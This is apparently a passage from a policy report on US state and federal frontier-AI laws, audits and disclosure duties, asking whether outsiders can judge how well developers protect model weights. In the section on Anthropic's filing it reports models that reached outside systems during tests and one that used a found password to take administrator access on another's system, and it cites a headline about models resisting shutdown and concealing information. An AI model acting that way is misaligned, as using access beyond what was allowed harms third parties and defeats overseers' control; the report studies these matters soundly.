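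SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees, so it probably excludes a contractor who guards the data centre or an engineer at the cloud company that runs the model. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An older section of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact, may still help other employees who report violations.

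Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company has to give the reporting employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in a report. An employee who sues over retaliation in California can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

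Illinois copied most of these rules but not the ones on legal fees and proof. It also added its emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive a report. New York's act has no whistleblower section. From 2027, California's Attorney General will publish yearly anonymised totals of employee reports. These will be no easier to interpret than the incident counts, because few or no reports could mean either good security or staff who are afraid to report.

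### Enforcement so far

No penalty case under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026, and California's November suit against OpenAI rests on older laws. The closest thing to a test of the act came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it, according to Fortune. The accusation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own safety framework called for in such a model. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No decision by the Attorney General on the accusation is publicly known.

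The Midas Project's accusation did not concern weight security, but it shows what outsiders need to make such an accusation. OpenAI had published a capability level, a safeguard tied to it, and a system card describing the release, so the Midas Project could compare them. The security chapter of OpenAI's compliance framework does not tie safeguards to capability levels in this way, so if OpenAI had moved the same model's weights to a badly protected server, the Midas Project would have had no published statement to cite against it.

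### The Illinois audit

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, introduces the first requirement for developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

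The audit covers section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on the framework, the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries, and the ban on false statements. The framework has to address how the company protects unreleased weights, and section 10 requires the company to follow its framework, so the audit covers weight security. It doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in section 15. An auditor would check whether the company looks for incidents in the way its framework describes, but the act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company reported them to the state.

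Auditors check a company's security against whatever the company wrote. Suppose one developer promises that two people will approve every export of weights. If its auditor examines 200 exports and finds three with only one approval, it may have to report a material deviation. Another developer promises "appropriate access controls" and lets any of 300 engineers export the weights alone. Its auditor could find that it has substantially complied. Someone comparing the two reports would conclude that the second company was more secure.

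The act requires the auditor to use generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those govern how auditors gather and weigh evidence, not how well a company should protect a file from spies. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. This part could go further than the company's promises, because a demanding auditor could use it to criticise a control that exists on paper but fails in practice.

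Independence rules bar the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the company chooses the auditor without state approval, pays it and can replace it the following year. The act also doesn't stop the auditor from reviewing a system it helped design. Auditors must have employed or contracted with experts in the safety of frontier models. Those experts may know how to test whether a model would help build a weapon but have never defended a network against an intelligence service.

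The auditor can see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may forbid copying, restrict notes and require the auditor to read on its premises. An auditor could study access logs and the results of past attack exercises. It probably could not try to steal the weights as a test, since the act grants access to materials and does not mention tests on live systems.

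Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The National Law Review (2026) wrote that the state gets the full reports, but the act gives officials a redacted copy even when they ask for access. The act's public-records exemption mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so the legislature apparently expected some to reach the state another way, perhaps in an investigation.

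The company makes the redactions itself. It could reasonably black out a finding that one engineer can export the weights without approval, at least until it has fixed the problem. Removing the auditor's overall conclusion would be harder to justify. The methodology section is also useful to outsiders because it must describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. An auditor that read policies and interviewed managers has learned much less about weight security than one that traced every copy of the weights.

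The act sets deadlines for hiring the auditor and publishing the result, but not for finishing the audit. A company that hired an auditor in late 2028 might publish its first report in 2029. A company that skips the audit risks the usual penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will accept a federal regime in place of its own if that regime requires equivalent independent audits, as a regime under the FRONTIER Act might.

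### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a frontier developer to be audited. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both, according to MLex (2026).

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems and must propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. If an AI system later causes harm and its developer ends up in court, an audit under these standards is relevant but not conclusive, which gives companies some reason to pay for one.

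*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a framework for assessing the safety risks of AI systems. A stolen model can pose such risks, but the act does not list weight security as something to assess, so a verification organisation could include it or leave it out. An organisation's own cybersecurity lapses are among the grounds for suspending it. This is sensible, because a verifier with notes on several developers' defences would be worth attacking.

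The annual reports that these organisations send to the state and the legislature will describe their methods, funding and governance, but need not contain results for any particular company.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If a developer asked for an audit of whether it follows the weight-security section of its SB 53 framework, that audit would fit the definition.

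The independence rules in *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) are stricter than Illinois'. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject being audited. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead. Every report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything the auditor did not assess and material gaps in its access. These disclosures would be very useful for judging security, because they would show whether an auditor found no weakness or was not allowed to look. But the report goes to the audited company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it.

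Auditors must use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards exist for ordinary corporate security, including ISO 27001. There is no established standard for protecting model weights against intelligence services, because RAND's lists are only benchmarks and the SL5 standard is still new. An auditor could therefore use ISO 27001 and never test the company against intelligence services, the attackers who matter most.

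### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It covers weight security only to the extent that a company counts it among its internal controls, and it sets no legal minimum for the quality of those controls. A federal assessment regime promised in a June executive order is also voluntary, and MLex reported criticism of the administration for keeping the regime's details private.

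Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion...* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company for months could notice problems that a yearly audit would miss, such as engineers sharing passwords or security jobs that stay vacant. Whether evaluators examine such problems depends on the terms each company gives them, and Amodei proposed this as part of a plan to control the pace of AI progress, not to protect weights.

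| Arrangement | Compulsory? | Weight security in scope? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, through the framework | The company's own framework |
| California SB 813 | No | Not named, but possible | Methods the organisation proposes, under state criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration from 2029, but no duty to hire an auditor | If the audit covers that part of SB 53 | Recognised industry standards, where available |
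| White House accord | No | If the company counts it as an internal control | None that a court can enforce |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Depends on each company's terms | Depends on each company's terms |

A company could make its pledge on evaluators enforceable by writing it into its SB 53 framework, since breaking the framework carries a penalty. It could also give the evaluators a written standard, such as RAND's SL4 list, and let them publish how many of its items they were able to check. Either step would carry a security risk, because every evaluator with access to the company's offices and systems is another insider whom an intelligence service could bribe or impersonate. The company would therefore have to vet and monitor the people evaluating it.

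## Whether the gap can be worked out from what is disclosed

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much of its security, but most people have only the documents. An optimist could still argue that the documents are enough to work out the security gap. The argument depends on four claims:

1. The disclosure duties make developers publish true statements about their security.
2. Readers can compare those statements across developers.
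3. Readers can translate them into a level of protection, meaning the class of attacker that a developer could stop.
4. Readers know which level the developer needs.

A reader who is 80 percent sure of each of the four claims, and considers them independent, should be about 41 percent sure that all four are true.

### What each law draws out

The table shows who receives each of the five indicators under the four AI instruments.

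| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and staff | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Attacker defended against | Not required | Not required | Regulator only | Not required |
| Measures in place | Public | Public | Regulator only, with a public outline | Public |
| Independent test results | Not required | Not required | Regulator only | Public, but only on compliance |
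| Breaches and near misses | Regulator only, rarely for theft | Regulator only, rarely for theft | Regulator only | Regulator only |

Some of the cells marked "public" may represent little actual disclosure, since a few general sentences can satisfy California's duty and the Illinois auditor checks a company only against its own framework. Readers outside the AI Office have to start from the published descriptions.

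### Whether the statements are true

Critics doubt that companies put their real practices into the documents that the law requires. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game.

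Even if a framework's promises are weak, its specific statements are probably accurate, because the acts ban misleading ones. The critics' point applies more to how much a company chooses to write. The California Report reached a similar view of the voluntary documents that came before SB 53. It found much of the industry's transparency performative and limited by "systemic opacity in key areas", according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

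Companies listed on the US stock market have had this kind of duty for longer. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates that market, adopted two cybersecurity rules. A listed company must describe in its annual report how it manages material cybersecurity risks (those important to a reasonable investor), whether it uses outside assessors, and how its board and managers oversee the work. It must also file a public notice on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Neither rule makes a company publish its security budget or name the attackers it can stop. The SEC had proposed requiring more detailed annual descriptions, but cut back the requirements after companies objected that the details would help attackers.

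Research on older filings suggests that such text carries some information. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely each listed company's warnings about cyber risk resembled those of companies that had already been attacked. Companies with more similar warnings were more likely to be attacked later. Their shares also returned up to 8.3 percent a year more than others, as we would expect if investors want higher returns for bearing a real risk.

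That method cannot work for frontier developers because there are too few of them. A researcher would need about 500 company-years of records per group to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, companies with a 3.2 percent yearly chance of theft from companies with a 1 percent chance, the figures in the earlier example. Five developers observed for five years provide only 25 company-years.

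The breach notices have been less detailed than the rule's supporters hoped. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures from 48 companies after the rule's first year and found that fewer than one in ten described the material impact. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to use a different heading for incidents they had not judged material, so that investors would not confuse them with material ones.

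Some notices are more informative. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that a state-backed group had been taking email from its senior leaders and security staff since late November. The company had detected the intrusion on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began. In March it added that the intruders had used what they found to reach some of its source code. The state incident forms do not require that much detail.

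Companies have also misled investors about the kind of attacker that matters here. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies over their disclosures about the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence. Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million for describing its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which gigabytes of data had left its systems. Avaya, which sells communications software, had disclosed that the intruder read a limited number of emails, but not that the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files. The SEC settlements corrected these accounts nearly four years after the attack became known.

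The SEC also sued SolarWinds. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the company's general risk warnings, but let the agency proceed with its claim about a statement on the company's website describing its passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. A cautious lawyer would conclude that vague warnings are safer than specific claims, and SB 53 gives companies the same incentive to be vague.

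### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first frontier AI company on the stock market. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, but AI models are only part of their business. OpenAI has published no prospectus. It filed confidentially in June, but its chief executive has signalled that it will not go ahead with a listing for now, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Khaleej Times mentions reports of an OpenAI listing in 2027.

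Anthropic's prospectus, a form called an S-1, became public on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, an expert on stock listings told CBS News, so length alone means little.

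The filing lists more kinds of attackers than most of the company's safety documents. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it mentions nation-states and state-sponsored groups, insiders, people who might take a job at Anthropic under a false identity, and employees whom outsiders might pressure for information. But an investor can't learn from a list of possible attackers whether the company could stop them. The Unisys settlement also shows why a statement that a breach "could" happen is poor evidence that none has happened yet, although a company that now wrote this while knowing of a breach would be taking a legal risk.

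Investors can learn a good deal about Anthropic's finances from its IPO filing, but the reported figures include no security budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a category far too broad to show what the company spends on protecting weights. An earlier draft of the filing did not disclose research spending either, according to Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'*, which also reports that Anthropic had previously said 6 percent of its computing power went to safety work. Accounting rules do not require companies to report security as a separate cost.

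The S-1 is more useful on particular events. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. The filing also covers four models that reached outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on, against instructions. In one session, a model found a stored password and used it to become an administrator on someone else's system. The session lengths give outsiders a rough clue to how long a model could act outside its test environment before anyone intervened, though the people running the tests may not have been watching for this.

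In an essay on 30 November, which Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more and wrote that no security incident had prompted it. He also wrote that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

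These numbers come closer to the spending indicator than anything in a legal framework, but each has limits. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 100 people are about 2 percent of the staff. They will work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards as well as security, and Amodei did not say how many will protect weights. The count of 18,000 fixes, like a count of reported incidents, rises with search effort as well as with the number of flaws. Amodei considered the scale typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry.

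An outsider could also treat the delay as security spending. Mowshowitz cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion over six weeks. If the delay eventually cost Anthropic 5 percent of that, it would lose about $390 million, nearly three times the $133 million that the shareholders' interest justified in the earlier example. The 5 percent is a guess, and part of the delay was for alignment. Still, a company that delays its main product to protect its weights gives up something of value, and outsiders can observe the delay even if they never see a budget.

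A theft at Anthropic could now become public even if it hurt nobody. If the bribed administrator from the earlier example had copied Anthropic's weights, California and New York would not require a report, but the SEC's rules probably would require a public notice. Anthropic would struggle to argue that investors in a $2 trillion company would not care about the theft of its main asset. The Attorney General could delay the notice on national security grounds, and probably would if the thief were an intelligence service that the government was still watching. OpenAI, as a private company, would have no such duty. The SEC rule may also not last, since five banking associations petitioned the agency in May 2025 to withdraw the four-day notice.

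### Whether readers can compare companies

Comparison would be easiest if every developer had to report a number on the same scale. The Pentagon has tried this with its contractors, using the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, on which xAI bases its standards. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so scores run from 110 down to −203. From November 2020, companies handling sensitive information had to enter a score in a Pentagon database to win new contracts. At first, nearly all of them assessed themselves.

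Some of these scores were badly wrong. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the US Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, a difference of 246 points on a 313-point scale. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million to settle the case in March 2025. The Justice Department also accused the Georgia Institute of Technology of reporting a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university settled for $875,000 in September 2025, without a court ruling on the claim.

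Whistleblowers brought both cases, so the cases are probably among the worst and cannot be used to establish the typical error. But the Pentagon generalized from its experience and created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its timetable requires many contractors to have a certificate from an outside assessor from 10 November 2026. A company can obtain a provisional certificate with 88 points and must then fix the remaining shortfalls within 180 days.

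The security of AI developers is even harder to compare than that of the Pentagon's contractors was in 2020, because the state acts set no common list of security measures. A mandatory score would fix that, but companies with the same score could still differ in how secure they are. For example, a Pentagon contractor that lacks one five-point requirement and one that lacks five one-point requirements both score 105, although the first might be much easier to steal from.

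The best argument for optimism is that readers can compare a company's disclosures with its earlier ones, where differences in drafting style matter less. This would show whether a developer had lowered its stated target, but not whether it was still safer than a competitor whose framework had never stated one.

### From a description to a level of protection

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer could stop a state-backed operation, and the developer then publishes one of the three pieces of evidence below. The probabilities are invented, but any reasonable change to them would leave the results in the same order.

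| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the developer is well defended | Chance of seeing it if the developer is badly defended | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph on encryption, two-person approval and monitoring | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| An elite private team tried to steal the weights for six weeks and failed | 95% | 30% | 58% |
| A team with an intelligence agency's tools tried and failed | 95% | 5% | 89% |

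A company's published paragraph about its security barely changes a reader's estimate of that security, even if every word is true, because a badly defended company could truthfully publish the same paragraph. To learn much, a reader needs evidence that a badly defended company would struggle to produce, which the laws mostly don't require.

The strongest argument for government testing is that private testers can imitate criminals well but not intelligence agencies, which keep their best methods secret. A private team that fails to get in has shown only that its own methods do not work. The Pentagon follows this reasoning at the top level of CMMC, which covers information that the most capable attackers are likely to want. A contractor there must meet 24 extra requirements from NIST SP 800-172, and a Pentagon team does the assessment instead of a private firm.

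Amodei's essay comes close to this position but does not adopt it. He wants mandatory testing of frontier models by government agencies or licensed private organisations, with regulators able to block training or release if they judge the risks unacceptable. He would also require companies to assess their security before training begins. His proposal covers much more than weight security, and an agency might use its limited staff to test what models can do and leave others to check the systems that store the weights.

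He also wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Mowshowitz doubts this will work as promised. He writes that evaluators already inside companies appear to get less access than employees, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That property includes secrets a spy would look for, so the restriction may be sensible, but an evaluator who cannot see the systems that hold the weights cannot judge them.

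Even a government test would leave some uncertainty. The agency would test against its own country's methods, and a Chinese or Russian intelligence service may use different ones. The results would also show the company's security only at the time of the test, and a developer that passed in March could open a new data centre in June that the test did not cover.

### Which level a developer needs

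The remaining claim, that outsiders know how secure the company ought to be, is uncertain. RAND's scale suggests that SL4 or SL5 is needed against state-backed attackers, but RAND's own experts disagreed about what would stop them. The level of security needed also changes over time. If AI tools can find 18,000 flaws in the systems of a company that takes security seriously, a foreign intelligence service with similar tools can find some of them too, so defences that were adequate in 2025 may not be in 2027.

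For many purposes, a reader needs to know only that a company needs protection against a certain attacker and does not claim to have it, not the company's exact security level. Anthropic's publications come close to allowing this comparison, because a reader can infer from them that the company expects attackers it has not promised to stop. Its S-1 lists nation-states among the threats to its proprietary data, but the company has committed only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which in 2025 did not cover state programmes targeting the company.

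The inference shows the direction of the gap but not its size. The restricted clusters suggest that Anthropic is trying to do better than it promised. The inference works only for a company that writes about its limits, and OpenAI's framework does not discuss the company's limits.

### Evidence for later laws, or a reason to write them now

Not all supporters of the disclosure laws claim that the public can measure security. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks locking in bad policy, while waiting could leave society exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies, which hold most of the expertise, disclose evidence that can inform later laws. They call the act a critical first step and want California to build up its capacity for outside assessment. Some of the report's contributors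 have since joined Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of them will now be applying the law or complying with it.

John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up with. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues more modestly that SB 53 mostly turns what large companies already claim to do into a common duty, which levels the playing field. It expects the larger effect to be cultural, as investors and customers start asking for the same reports.

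Bailey's reason applies less well to weight security than to model behaviour. Rules about which answers a chatbot may give can become outdated within a year, but separate networks, vetted staff and limits on who can copy a file become outdated much more slowly. RAND's 2024 lists of such measures are still the usual reference at the end of 2026. Lawmakers could require some of these measures now with little risk that a new model would make them pointless.

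The Carnegie argument depends on whether the evidence arrives. For several risks it probably will, since developers must publish assessments of what their models can do. For theft it mostly will not, because the California and New York definitions leave out thefts that injure nobody. A legislature waiting for incident reports to reveal a problem with weight security could miss several thefts. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also warns that the quarterly summaries, which companies must file even when nothing has changed, could bury real risks under paperwork unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns.

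Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that disclosure without standards is not enough. It calls the act a good first step but objects that a company could comply while writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The act also has no systematic check on whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. ARI adds that the act does not require companies to reduce the catastrophic risks they find, and that the state has no emergency power to step in.

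Since ARI published its case, Illinois has adopted audits, which weakens one of ARI's complaints. New York has also removed its requirement of reasonable cybersecurity protections, which strengthens ARI's demand for standards. That demand is the harder of the two to answer on weight security, because audits alone do not supply a standard. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set standards and update the rules, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree.

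The case for government testing goes further than ARI does, since a company could meet a written standard and still have its weights stolen by a capable intelligence service. But unless lawmakers required the tester to publish at least the outcome, the results would probably be kept secret for the same reasons companies give now, and the public would learn only that a test had taken place.
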